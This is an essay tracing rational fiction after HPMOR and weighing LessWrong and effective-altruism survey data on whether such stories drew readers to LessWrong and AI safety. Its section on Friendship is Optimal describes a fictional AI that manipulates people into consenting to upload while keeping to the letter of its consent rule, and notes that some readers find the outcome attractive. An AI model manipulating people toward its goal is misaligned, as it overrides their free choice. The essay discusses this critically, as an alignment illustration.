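# Rational fiction after Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and whether it brought readers to LessWrong and AI safety

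## How HPMOR gave rise to a genre and a community

Rational fiction is a genre of mostly online stories in which characters pursue their goals through reasoning that the reader can follow. Most of its writers are amateurs who publish chapter by chapter on free websites. Many write fan fiction, which borrows the characters or the world of an existing work. The genre took shape after 2010 around one such story, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The genre's readers gather on a Reddit forum, r/rational.

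Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence, best known for warning that a sufficiently capable AI could destroy humanity. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum on how to reason better. Its users and the people around related blogs and meetups make up the rationalist community. They study the biases that psychologists have catalogued and try to hold beliefs only as firmly as the evidence allows, and many of them share Yudkowsky's worry about AI. HPMOR brought a good number of its readers to LessWrong. It is less clear whether later stories did the same, and the answer depends partly on what those stories were meant to do.

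HPMOR ran on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Its 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words cover only Harry's first year at Hogwarts. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise the orphaned Harry on science and rational thinking. At Hogwarts, he tests magic by experiment with Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. One result is that he learns to transfigure part of an object. Other wizards believe they can transfigure only whole objects, but Harry reasons from physics that an object's boundary isn't fundamental.

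Yudkowsky wrote the story to promote the rationalist community and the skills he was teaching on LessWrong, and the chapters explain ideas from cognitive science, philosophy and the scientific method. By his own account, the plot came to him when he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, and he noted only later that many potential readers would already know the setting. He later used HPMOR to raise money for the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs courses based on his work. Fans recorded an audiobook and translated the text into more than a dozen languages. In 2018, over 7,000 people paid for a Russian printing of more than 20,000 copies.

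### The 2009 essay

The idea of rational fiction is a year older than HPMOR. A LessWrong user had asked which childhood stories had influenced people towards rationality. In *Rationalist Fiction*, a short post there on 19 March, Yudkowsky (2009) extended the question to novels of every kind and asked where he could find explicitly rationalist fiction.

Yudkowsky did not count Sherlock Holmes or the many other characters who claim to use logic. Holmes happens on the right clues and his long chains of deduction come out correct as if by magic, so a reader can't "go out and do it at home". Yudkowsky preferred A. E. van Vogt's Null-A novels, a science fiction series begun in the 1940s whose name stands for "non-Aristotelian". The books imagine a society that trains its members in General Semantics, a real system of mental habits devised by Alfred Korzybski. One of Korzybski's maxims is that the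 map is not the territory, meaning that a person's picture of a thing can be wrong without the thing being any different. Another habit is to number things that share a name, such as rose 1 and rose 2, as a reminder that what holds for one may not hold for the other.

From these novels *Rationalist Fiction* derives three conditions:

- The hero is not a mutant. He has studied techniques that other members of his society also use.
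- The author tells the reader what at least some of the principles are.
- The reader is in the hero's shoes at the moment he applies them, and does not have to wait for a triumphant explanation afterwards.

Holmes fails these tests because his talent is particular to him, Conan Doyle states little that a reader could reuse, and Holmes explains his deductions after he has made them. Van Vogt's hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, passes because he gained his skill through training, the books explain some of what he learned, and the reader follows his thoughts as he consciously distinguishes two different things that share a name.

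Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought this unfair to Holmes. One argued that Holmes usually impresses the client with a deduction and explains it, which shows the reader how to make the later deduction that solves the case, and that the text contains the clues for it. But another found most of the early cases impossible to solve, and a third recalled that Watson's description of a Chinese coin used as an ornament is so indirect that even a reader who knows what such a coin looks like would miss it. The coin is the better evidence, since it shows that a clue can be in the text and still not help the reader.

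Besides the Null-A books, Yudkowsky could name only one work that met the full standard: Marc Stiegler's novel *David's Sling*, whose heroes also get their abilities from systematic training. If he required only the third condition, he could add Greg Egan's *Distress*, some of Lawrence Watt-Evans's novels and an episode of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. He asked readers what he had missed. The most popular reply was *Scooby-Doo*, because the ghost always has a natural explanation. Someone else proposed Terry Pratchett's *The Wee Free Men*, whose heroine saves herself by noticing what is actually in front of her and checking her thoughts for distortions. The blogger Scott Alexander argued for R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* trilogy, but someone objected that its hero catches arrows and reads minds from the muscles of the face. In 2009, there was a standard and some candidate works, but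 not yet a genre.

Yudkowsky also explained the shortage by saying that an author has to know an interesting technique of rationality to show a character using it. Van Vogt drew on Korzybski, and Stiegler drew on the technologist Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson. When he began HPMOR, Yudkowsky could draw on several hundred of his own essays on reasoning.

### Rational and rationalist

Some writers who followed HPMOR did not want to teach, so the genre's terms came to distinguish fiction that teaches from fiction that doesn't. *Rationalist fiction brainstorming funtimes*, a LessWrong post that collects story ideas, uses "rationalist fiction" in the narrow sense, for stories meant to teach the audience cognitive skills by having characters model them. Its examples are HPMOR and *Luminosity*, a retelling of *Twilight* by the LessWrong user Alicorn.

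The wider term is rational fiction. *Rational Fic*, an article in the fan-run encyclopedia Fanlore, lists five features that r/rational uses to define the genre. Four apply to rational fiction in general: the characters solve problems through creative use of their knowledge and resources; the story makes the reasons for their decisions clear; the climax depends on a satisfying, intelligent solution; and the world follows known, consistent rules. The fifth, "aspiring rationalism", belongs to rationalist fiction, which the forum treats as a subcategory where the story focuses on how the characters think or try to think better.

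Domagoj Kurmaić's *Mother of Learning*, an original fantasy serial that ran from 2011 to 2020, has the first four features but little of the last. A student of magic falls into a time loop and relives the same month. He responds sensibly, studying, watching what changes between rounds, and carrying his knowledge forward while almost everyone around him forgets. The rules of the loop stay consistent, and he wins through preparation that the reader has seen. But most of what he learns is magic, and the story states few principles of reasoning that a reader could use, so it falls short on the second of the 2009 conditions. In *What are the best ways to publish rational fiction nowadays?*, a LessWrong discussion among writers, one contributor calls the serial "more of an edge case".

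*The Metropolitan Man* (2014), a Superman story by Alexander Wales, is closer to the line between the two. Wales tells it from the point of view of Lex Luthor, who sees a man do physically impossible things, asks what must really be going on, and considers what a nearly omnipotent alien might mean for everyone else on Earth. A reader could copy that way of thinking, though the story doesn't teach it systematically. Consistency is also a demanding rule. One reader gave up within minutes because Superman stops two cars with his hands, and stopping that abruptly would be as deadly as a crash. Others replied that a Superman story has to let its hero break some laws of physics.

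People use "rational" and "rationalist" more loosely than the definitions allow, so a story's label is a poor guide to whether it contains a lesson. LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist fiction* has the narrower term in its title but defines it by consistent worlds and by protagonists who think so clearly that an astute reader can predict them, rather than by teaching. HPMOR Podcast, which began as an audio version of HPMOR and later adapted other stories, also uses "rationalist", and its criteria include conflict between reasonable people whose values clash. Fanlore reports that many fans think all rational fiction should teach.

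Critics object that the definition is too broad and describes only competent storytelling, because any good story needs plausible characters and a coherent world. The forum's members regularly debate whether well-known works such as *Death Note* and *Artemis Fowl* belong, which gives the objection some support.

One possible answer is that much successful fiction lacks this competence. *On rationalist fiction* (2015), an essay on a personal blog, begins with the complaint that characters in popular fiction do dumb things or act out of character. On that view, rational fiction differs from other fiction in degree, because its writers avoid a shortcut that others take. A more precise answer is that rational fiction must offer a fair puzzle. LessWrong's guide to the fiction on its site requires problems that the reader could have solved first, and rules out geniuses who explain everything afterwards,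 such as Holmes and Artemis Fowl. Conan Doyle was a competent storyteller and still fails that test, so the test requires more than good writing. The critics are right that consistency and clear motives are not unique to any genre. The fair puzzle was not new in 2010 either, because detective novelists had been offering it since the 1920s.

### r/rational and the places around it

r/rational is where readers of the genre recommend stories to each other and argue over them. LessWrong sends its own users there for more fiction. Forum members have also put together a spreadsheet of recommended works, which turns up in *recommendations for ea themed sci fi and fantasy*, a thread on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning.

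Writers mostly host their chapters elsewhere and post links on the forum. According to a contributor to *What are the best ways to publish rational fiction nowadays?*, authors by custom link to their own work at most once a week, and other users' complaints enforce this more than the moderators do. The contributor wrote fast enough to break the rule, and so began bundling chapters together. An announcement on the forum brought a few hundred people to the first chapter of the contributor's serial, drew at least a handful of comments, and produced the serial's most dedicated readers. The contributor thinks the forum has far more subscribers than its traffic suggests, and that they are "starved for content". Another novelist in the discussion posted chapters for about a month, received no comments and gave up.

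Royal Road, a general site for web serials, has a larger audience. According to the same discussion, *Mother of Learning* is its top story of all time. Many fans of rational fiction read the site, but few of its readers are looking for the genre, and one participant thinks there are too few of them to influence what does well there.

The genre's own sites have been less successful. In 2015 Ray Alez announced rationalfiction.io, an archive where people could publish, find and discuss stories, with *The Metropolitan Man* on its main page. The site was defunct by 2020, according to Fanlore. *Rational Fiction*, a discussion group outside Reddit inspired by r/rational and the HPMOR forum r/hpmor, has a few dozen readers.

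The podcast *Rationally Writing* (Daystar Eld and Wales, 2016), about how to write stories that make sense, has lasted better. Daystar Eld, a pen name, wrote *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, another long fan fiction serial, and Wales wrote *The Metropolitan Man*. Their early episodes are largely about craft. They warn against the "idiot ball", where a character turns stupid because the plot requires it, and against soapboxing, which they regard as a particular hazard of rational fiction. Two episodes on magic systems discuss how to limit magic and why nobody in the story's world had thought of a clever invention before. They have made 73 episodes, the latest in 2026. Such a long run for a show about a small genre suggests that people are still writing these stories as well as reading them.

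### What HPMOR caused and what it inherited

The order of events supports the view that HPMOR gave rise to the genre. In March 2009, Yudkowsky knew of two authors who met his standard. By the end of August 2010, six months after the first chapter of HPMOR, LessWrong users had a discussion thread for *Luminosity*. Fanlore describes both *Luminosity* and *The Metropolitan Man* as responses by authors who applied the concept to other fictional worlds. People in the community remember it the same way. When someone in *recommendations for ea themed sci fi and fantasy* wondered why rationalists should favour fan fiction in particular, the reply was that the reasons were probably historical, because HPMOR had been the first real piece of rational fiction and many authors followed it.

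The prevalence of fan fiction in the genre is better evidence of HPMOR's influence than anyone's memory. None of the three conditions requires fan fiction, and every book Yudkowsky praised in 2009 was an original work. Yet by 2015, according to an offhand estimate in *On rationalist fiction*, HPMOR made up most of the genre by word count, and *My Little Pony* fan fiction made up most of it by number of titles. The simplest explanation is that writers were copying HPMOR, though fan fiction also suits the genre because readers who know the original can see at once what a cleverer hero does differently.

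LessWrong also contributed to rational fiction independently of HPMOR. Alicorn, who wrote *Luminosity*, had joined the discussion of rationalist fiction under Yudkowsky's essay a year before HPMOR existed. The history episode by Daystar Eld and Wales places the genre's roots in the LessWrong community and treats both Yudkowsky and Alicorn as the genre's flagship writers. According to Fanlore, many of the early enthusiasts also came from LessWrong. They cannot be counted as readers whom the stories brought to LessWrong, because they were already using the site.

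The elements of rational fiction are older than the genre or its community. Van Vogt was dramatising techniques of reasoning in the 1940s, and fans now count as rational some works that HPMOR did not influence, such as Ted Chiang's story "Exhalation" (2008). HPMOR gave the genre a very long worked example and a readership that wanted more when it ended.

Some of that readership has no tie to LessWrong. *On rationalist fiction* argues for separating the fiction from LessWrong, because its techniques are tools that writers can use outside the culture that produced them. A contributor to *What are the best ways to publish rational fiction nowadays?* remarks that Wales's later serial *Worth the Candle* is popular enough that people who know nothing about rationality read it and enjoy it.

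## What the stories teach and where they send their readers

A story can give readers who have never heard of LessWrong a reason to go there by making them curious about reasoning or AI. Its author can do so more directly, with a link or an appeal in the notes. The best-known stories related to HPMOR differ widely in both respects.

### Aliens who will not be persuaded

Yudkowsky was writing fiction for his readers before HPMOR. His eight-part science fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* began on 30 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he published before he started LessWrong. He explains in the preface that he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics". Naturalistic metaethics is the study of what moral words mean in a world that consists only of natural things.

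AI has almost no role in the plot. The opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, is set in a future "where AI never worked" but people reach other stars through wormholes. A research ship goes to look at an exploded star and meets an alien ship there for the same reason. The aliens seem friendly and send over an enormous archive, and the crew learn from it that the aliens eat their own children. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest as they are eaten.

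The ship's psychologist works out how this came about. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time, kept them in a common pen and could not grow enough food for them all. Tribes that culled the young raised more survivors, so they punished any parent who spared a child. The species' sense of honour, friendship and loyalty evolved from the emotions that had enforced the cull. The crew call the aliens Babyeaters. They love their children, yet their word for "good" literally means eating children. Their technology would now let each parent have only one child, but they keep the cull because they regard it as the central truth of life.

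One officer asks whether humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, doubts it. He later explains that humans ask what is right, while the Babyeaters ask what the baby-eating thing to do is, so they are not answering the human question wrongly. The Babyeaters have science, probability theory, art, empathy and a sense of fairness, which is most of what a reader might expect to change their minds. They have also abolished war, though only after the supporters of science killed everyone who rejected it.

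A third ship then arrives, with technology far beyond the other two. Its crew, the Superhappies, have removed pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict from their lives. They also feel the suffering of others, and they see humans who let a child suffer much as humans see the Babyeaters. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. Humans would give up pain, and the Superhappies would take up art and humour. Both would also eat young that had never been conscious. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies destroy their ship.

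Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal" ending, the Confessor stuns the ship's pilot and humanity accepts the bargain. In the "True" ending, he stuns Akon, the ship's leader, who is sane but would keep his word to the Superhappies. The Confessor takes command, which his profession forbids, and the crew blow up the star of Huygens, a human colony on the route to Earth. This cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, but they can still reach the Babyeaters and rescue the children. It also kills most of the colony's fifteen billion people, who have less than four hours to leave.

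After the fifth part, Yudkowsky told his readers that the second ending would count as the true one only if somebody thought of it before he posted the first. The comments on *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* contain dozens of attempts. Several people thought of destroying Huygens, some wanted to threaten the Superhappies with exploding stars, and others thought the deal reasonable. One commenter objected that the deal was not a compromise, because the Babyeaters had rejected it and would never have offered such terms if they had been the stronger side. As a point about bargaining, that seems right to me, since the Superhappies chose the terms and then enforced them.

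Many readers also preferred the ending in which humanity accepts. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on a fan-run wiki about storytelling, attributes this to how Yudkowsky designed the Superhappies. They have friends, make new things and crossed space out of curiosity, so the usual objection to a life of engineered pleasure, that it would leave no room for friendship, creation or discovery, doesn't apply to them. Without that objection, the deaths at Huygens are much harder to justify. Yudkowsky had meant the Superhappies to be as nice as aliens could be while still opposed to human values, and he noticed that some of his readers agreed with them.

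The novella makes it easy to imagine a mind that reasons well, and is even kind, without wanting what humans want. It can't show that such minds are possible, because Yudkowsky invented the evolutionary histories that produce them in the story. A machine might likewise understand human morality perfectly and have no reason to follow it, but this conclusion isn't in the plot, so readers have to supply it themselves.

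The story's first readers could do so easily. Commenters on the fifth part refer without explanation to "FAI" (friendly AI) and to "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. When an alien in the story doubts that such an irrational species could build a spaceship, the Confessor replies that humans try to overcome their biases, a joke for these readers about the blog's name. They had little left to be recruited to, but the story could soon reach other people because the novelist Peter Watts wrote about it on his blog in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*.

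### A goal that is almost right

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, also features a powerful and well-meaning mind that wants to change people, but this time it is an AI. According to the story's article on TV Tropes, another fan-run catalogue, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, a leading AI expert who runs the game studio, builds an artificial version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. She gives this "Celest-A.I." one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. It may do so only with their consent.

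Celest-A.I. can satisfy people's values far more fully in a world it controls, so it wants them to upload, which means leaving their bodies and living on as minds inside the game. The consent rule requires each person to say yes, but it doesn't limit what the AI does to get that answer. The AI therefore has a reason to learn what each person longs for or fears, and to make the offer when they are most likely to accept. The game makes this easier because its players already spend their time with the AI.

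Every departure also makes the next one more likely. According to TV Tropes, in *Always Say No*, a story by Defoloce with the same setting, most of the population has already uploaded and civilisation has all but collapsed. Celest-A.I. enlists a former soldier, Greg, to reach people who are now willing to go. Anyone who agrees at that point is choosing between a paradise and a world ruined by the AI's earlier successes. The AI has kept to its rule, but the choice is much less free than the one the first players had. An anonymous forum commenter in *Some nitpicks* considers the whole process manipulation. I think that fairly describes at least the later cases.

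The goal has other gaps. Hanna's wording ties satisfaction to friendship and ponies, so someone whose ideal life contains neither has to accept them anyway. Iceman's own summary specifies "human" values, which gives no weight to any other kind of mind. And nothing in the goal prevents the AI from making new minds for the convenience of existing ones. A reader who started a forum thread called *Friendship is Optimal* was horrified that the AI creates thinking beings merely as a means of satisfying others. The reader called the story a perfect example of what happens when the builders of a godlike AI get only the tiniest part wrong.

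Others find the result attractive. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the risks of AI, calls the novella "quasi-utopian". The essay's argument starts from a future in which an AI is better than everyone at everything, including art and statesmanship. Even if the AI were benevolent, people might feel inferior and alone, since their friends would prefer the AI's company to theirs. Celest-A.I. solves this by giving each uploaded person a social world made to fit them.

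The two sides agree about what happens in the story but disagree about what should count in judging it. Celest-A.I. does extremely well if all that matters is whether people end up with lives they value, but badly if it also matters how it won their agreement or what it made their new friends for. Some readers have a more basic doubt about whether the mind in the game is the same person or only a copy, in which case the people who said yes have died.

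This is the story most directly about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Readers new to the subject can see from the plot why a kindly worded instruction might not be enough. Iceman described it to LessWrong as a story about an optimizer, a system that steers the world towards a goal. Iceman had shared a draft with the site's users and thanked those who "came out and helped edit it". Iceman later posted *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016) there.

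Iceman published the finished version of *Friendship is Optimal* in November 2012 on FIMFiction, a site for *My Little Pony* fan fiction. Most readers there were new to the story's argument, unlike the first readers of *Three Worlds Collide*, who already knew that story's similar argument. Steven Bukal, one of the LessWrong users who commented on the draft of *Friendship is Optimal*, advised trying it on "non-LW bronies", adult fans of the cartoon who did not use LessWrong, to find out which ideas needed more explanation. His advice is good evidence that people involved expected the story to reach outsiders.

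Other writers then extended its reach with stories set in the same universe. Besides *Always Say No*, the best known is *Caelum Est Conterrens* by Chatoyance. At least one reader discovered the setting through that spin-off, asked where the universe came from, and learned that the top of every page linked to Iceman's original. But the link led to another story, so a reader who followed it would still have had to find LessWrong from there.

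### A heroine with a notebook

*Luminosity*, which Alicorn began in 2010, has a much closer connection to LessWrong and none to AI. It retells *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer's novel about Bella, a teenager who falls in love with a vampire. Goodreads' *Luminosity* (2010) dates the ebook's first publication to 8 November 2010, but Alicorn had already been releasing the story as a serial. Alicorn also kept a copy on a personal website.

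The wiki entry *Luminosity fanfiction* describes the new Bella as a "rational self-awareness-junkie" who writes down everything that crosses her mind in a notebook. This technique gives her a record of thoughts that would otherwise be easy to forget or revise afterwards. She can reread it to see what she wanted at the time and notice if she has since been telling herself something else.

Alicorn shows what the habit of self-examination adds by changing very little else at first. The early chapters follow the events of *Twilight* closely, but Bella explains them to herself differently, so a reader who knows the original can compare the two Bellas in the same situation. After a few thousand words, her choices have made the plot unrecognisable.

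Alicorn thought that Meyer's Bella could have become the Bella of *Luminosity* by making a handful of different choices at the age of nine, ten or eleven. J. K. Rowling's Harry differs from Yudkowsky's in too many ways for such a small change to turn one into the other. Readers can also copy Bella's use of a notebook, but not Harry's childhood with an Oxford professor. On this point *Luminosity* meets the 2009 standard for rationalist fiction better than HPMOR does, since that standard requires a hero whose skill comes from training.

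Only part of the story is about self-knowledge. One LessWrong reader complained that it missed the chance to show people how to be rational with those they love, and turned to vampire politics and war instead. In *Luminosity Twilight fanfic discussion thread*, Alicorn answered a different complaint by pointing out that the setting has immortal vampires who can make more vampires. A heroine who thinks clearly about what she wants is bound to notice that making vampires could save people from death.

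The title of *Luminosity* points to LessWrong, where Alicorn had already written a sequence of posts with the same name about how to know one's own mind. The novel puts that subject into a story. In the discussion thread, one reader credits the novel with finally getting them to read the posts, which they had taken for new-age self-help, and says it eased their "Harry withdrawal". This reader had therefore come from HPMOR and was already using LessWrong, so the novel led them to more of a site they already knew.

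Alicorn wrote a sequel, *Radiance*. *Luminosity Twilight fanfic discussion thread 3* describes a plan for weekly short stories after that, but no third novel, because Alicorn had other work outside fan fiction. By then the series mainly served its existing readers.

### A hiring notice in the author's notes

Yudkowsky was far more direct in HPMOR's own notes. In *Author's Note 119*, posted on 10 March 2015, four days before the last chapter, Yudkowsky (2015) recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded to work on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that MIRI was looking for at least one new executive, who would have to start and run complicated projects without supervision. It was also "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to do technical work on the alignment problem, and he linked to its research.

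The MIRI notice is only one short paragraph. Before it, Yudkowsky asked readers to nominate HPMOR for a Hugo, a leading science fiction award, and to put him in touch with Rowling about publishing it for charity. After it, he discussed at length what he might write next. But he put the notice's key words in bold, and even readers who skipped the notes could see a permanent link to the Center for Applied Rationality in the main menu of HPMOR's website.

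Later in the note, Yudkowsky says it would be hard to explain briefly why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be a good way to recruit competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. He makes a similar remark about his two years of blogging on rationality, which he credits with putting a nonprofit in a position to make mathematical progress on alignment. So by 2015 he saw the story as a recruiting tool for AI research. It is less certain whether he planned it that way in 2010, since by his own account the plot came first.

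The strategy makes more sense given how few people MIRI needed. Anyone who saw the notice had probably read nearly all of a very long story containing a good deal of cognitive science, and was therefore more likely than most people to be interested. If a handful of gifted mathematicians applied, the notice would have succeeded, even if every other reader ignored it. Yudkowsky also wrote that his fiction attracted sneering, from journalists among others, and that this harmed the projects people associated with him.

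The same note helped make a sequel possible. Yudkowsky had written an epilogue but held it back for at least a year so that other authors could continue the story first. Many did, and TV Tropes' *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* mentions a collection of 96 pieces of HPMOR fan fiction. The best-known continuation is *Significant Digits* (2015–2016), an online serial by Alexander D. TV Tropes reports that Yudkowsky read it and said he had considered making it part of the official story.

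*Significant Digits* takes place about seven years after HPMOR. Harry has transformed the wizarding world and is trying to unite it, abolish death and reach the stars. Draco Malfoy leads a reactionary coalition against him, and Hermione Granger hunts the soul-eating Dementors whether or not governments approve. The story is about what one person should do with great power when others have reasons to resist. AI comes up at most by analogy, through the magical vow from HPMOR that still restricts what Harry may do with his power.

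Readers normally had to finish HPMOR before starting the sequel, so they had already had every chance to follow HPMOR's links to LessWrong, and might have seen MIRI's notice as well. The sequel could therefore introduce few people to the community. Its main effect was probably to keep HPMOR's fans engaged for another year by giving them new chapters to discuss. Some who had enjoyed HPMOR but gone no further might have followed a link during that time.

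### Links that other people made

The texts show what a reader could have learned from each story and, where there is a notice or a link, what its author wanted the reader to do next. They are a poor guide to how many people did it. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a later LessWrong discussion of the first part of *Three Worlds Collide*, recalls first coming to the site through a link to that story, probably on TV Tropes. Yudkowsky hadn't placed the link, and nobody could have predicted it from the story. Judging by content alone, *Three Worlds Collide* should have been a poor introduction to AI risk, because it has no AI and its audience was existing followers, and *Friendship is Optimal* should have been the best.

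The opposite mistake is to infer that a story had a large effect because its content was suitable. *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a series of brief LessWrong posts, describes rational fiction as the foundation of much of the writing about AI doom. *Friendship is Optimal* certainly contains the relevant argument, but a *My Little Pony* fan could enjoy it and go on to another pony story. The text can't show how many readers went on to LessWrong or AI safety instead, so someone has to ask them.

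## What surveys of LessWrong and effective altruism show

LessWrong users have filled in surveys about themselves since 2009, and from 2011 on most of the surveys asked how they had found the site. Scott Alexander ran the early ones, and Screwtape, a LessWrong user who organises meetups, has run them since 2022. The answers are good evidence that HPMOR brought people to LessWrong, but they give much less evidence about later stories because the organisers seldom asked about those.

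### Arrivals through HPMOR

In 2023 and 2024 the question was "How did you find out about Less Wrong?", and one of the answers was "Referred by Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality". The results for earlier years use nearly the same label. A dash in the table means the results give no figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Came through HPMOR | Share | Had read all of HPMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
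| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 | 18.0% | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 | 22.1% | 55.7% (all so far) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 | 24.4% | 55.7% (all so far) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 | 25.6% | 59.7% |
| 2022 | 186 | 51 | 28.8% | – |
| 2023 | 558 | 149 | 28.5% | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 | 21.9% | – |

Up to 2014, the shares are percentages of everyone who took the survey. From 2022, they are percentages of those who answered the question, which makes them slightly higher. As percentages of everyone who took the survey, the last three would be 27.4%, 26.7% and 20.4%. Either way, roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents have named Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as their route to the site.

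HPMOR's rank among the answers depends on how the organisers group the other answers. In *2012 Survey Results* it came third, just behind links from other blogs (23.5%) and people who had been around since Overcoming Bias (22.4%). The Overcoming Bias group had shrunk to 14.0% by *2014 Survey Results*, which by itself would raise the share of every other answer. HPMOR has come first in each survey since 2022, but the recent surveys count links from Alexander's blog separately from links on other blogs. In 2024 those two kinds of link together brought in 72 people, while HPMOR brought in 57.

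HPMOR also seems to have reached women better than the blogs did. In the 2011 survey, 33% of the women and 17% of the men had come through HPMOR. The gap was smaller a year later, when women made up 14% of the people who came through HPMOR and about 10% of all respondents.

Many of the LessWrong users who had read HPMOR did not find the site through it. In the 2012 survey, 659 respondents had read every chapter published so far, but only 262 named the story as their route to LessWrong. So at least 397 of those readers, or 60%, had found the site some other way. Some of them probably read HPMOR because LessWrong users recommended it. Alexander recommended it in the survey results, with a link for the 18.5% of respondents who had never tried it.

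HPMOR kept bringing people in after it ended in March 2015. In the 2023 survey, 65 respondents who had been in the community for five years or less (21.5% of that group) said they had come through HPMOR, more than named any other source. The analysis of the 2024 survey looked only at people who had arrived within the past year, and 8 of those 42 (19.0%) had come through HPMOR. The 2024 figure is less reliable, because only 26 people in that survey reported being in the community for a year or less. The other 16 may have left the question blank.

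The 2024 survey is the latest with published results. Screwtape opened the next one, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, in December 2025 and planned to write up the answers in late January. LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, still listed no results from it in June 2026.

### Other fiction

The 2012 results have no separate answer for other fiction, so the only clues are the websites that people named. Fifteen people had come from Reddit and seven from TV Tropes, both places where someone might find a rational story. Together they made up about 1.9% of the 1,185 respondents on whom Alexander based that year's percentages. Even if all 22 had come because of a story other than HPMOR, that would be one person for every twelve who came through HPMOR.

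It would be a mistake to treat 1.9% as an upper limit, because fiction could be hiding in several other answers:

- Another 147 people came through a friend, who may have lent them a story or talked about one.
- About 278 people came through a link on another blog, but the sites that Alexander lists account for only 94 people. He left out any site with fewer than three referrals, and any answer he couldn't easily sort.
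- The answers he reports add up to only about 83% of respondents.

The true figure could also be lower than 1.9%. Reddit covers many subjects, and TV Tropes has an article on HPMOR itself, so some of the 22 may be unrelated to other stories.

The survey's date also matters because, of the stories most likely to bring in newcomers, only *Luminosity* and *Three Worlds Collide* had been around for long. Alexander opened the survey on 3 November 2012, the month in which Iceman published the finished *Friendship is Optimal*, and Wales didn't write *The Metropolitan Man* until 2014.

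The 2014 survey is more useful because its results include the answer "Referred by other fiction". Seventeen people (1.1%) chose it, compared with 385 for HPMOR. The results don't name the stories, and some of the 17 may have meant novels unrelated to rational fiction. Adding all 25 people who named Reddit that year brings the total to only 42, or 2.8%. In later surveys that offered the answer, about 1% of respondents chose it.

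The 2024 survey also asked people who had come from another blog or website to name it. Of the eighteen who did, one wrote "reddit" and none named r/rational or a story.

LessWrong users do pay attention to the genre, so neglect of it doesn't explain this. In the 2024 survey's question about membership of neighbouring communities, 20 people (7.7%) said they belonged to r/rational and another 55 (21.2%) said "sorta". In *2022 Survey Results*, respondents asked what rationalist fiction they had read added *Three Worlds Collide*, *Significant Digits*, *Mother of Learning* and Alicorn's *Radiance* to the titles listed. Three people gave Wales's *Worth the Candle* as their favourite book of any kind, and 15 gave HPMOR. In 2014, one person entered "CelestAI", the AI from *Friendship is Optimal*, as a religious denomination.

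Nearly three in ten respondents feel some attachment to r/rational, the genre's forum, while about one in a hundred came to LessWrong through fiction other than HPMOR. The most likely explanation is that people mostly went from LessWrong to r/rational, or found both through HPMOR. LessWrong directs its users to r/rational for more to read, and a reader who finished HPMOR and wanted something similar would soon have heard of both.

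The organiser of the recent surveys has suggested two reasons why the other stories barely appear in the results. The first is that HPMOR was more famous. It appeared on lists of the most-read fan fiction and was known to Harry Potter fans with no interest in LessWrong, whereas *Friendship is Optimal* and *The Metropolitan Man* were never as well known among fans of the works they borrow from. The second is that HPMOR directed readers to the site. Only one or two of its author's notes on FanFiction.Net seem to have told readers to visit LessWrong, but Yudkowsky published the story under the pen name "Less Wrong", so the site's name appeared alongside it.

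If HPMOR brought people in because it was famous, another modest serial will bring in few, whatever its author writes in the notes. But if the pointer brought them in, authors could easily bring in more by adding a link, and the organiser has invited them to try it. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because HPMOR had both fame and a pointer.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

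A reader who reached LessWrong might go on to the effective altruism movement, since the two communities overlap heavily. In 2014, 28.1% of LessWrong respondents called themselves effective altruists, although only 12.7% took part in the movement's community. In 2024, 26.0% said they were members of it.

LessWrong used to be one of the main ways people found effective altruism. In the movement's surveys, the share of people who first heard of it through LessWrong fell from 39.1% for 2014 to single digits. The 2014 figure may describe everyone surveyed or only that year's newcomers, and it doesn't separate those who came for Yudkowsky's fiction from those who came for the essays. The share may also have fallen only because other routes grew faster. In the other direction, 13 respondents (5.0%) in 2024 had reached LessWrong from an effective altruism site.

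The earliest of these figures also depend on where the organisers sent the survey. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists Results and Analysis* points out that nobody can tell who is an effective altruist without asking, so the organisers had to work out where effective altruists gathered. They warn that they may have reached too many people from some groups and too few from others. If LessWrong users were especially easy to reach, LessWrong's share in 2014 would be too high.

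The most relevant evidence would be a survey that asked people who work on AI safety what first drew them to the field and included fiction as a possible answer. LessWrong's index includes surveys of alignment researchers, but judging by their titles, these are about the resources, tools and working methods researchers use.

The general LessWrong surveys offer a rough substitute. In 2024, 62 respondents (23.8%) counted themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 said "sorta". The share who worked or studied in AI rose from 2.8% in 2014 to 15.4% in 2024. HPMOR's share of referrals fell slightly over that decade, so more readers arriving through HPMOR is unlikely to explain the rise. The growth of the AI industry is a simpler explanation. The published totals don't show whether people who came through HPMOR were more likely than others to enter AI safety.

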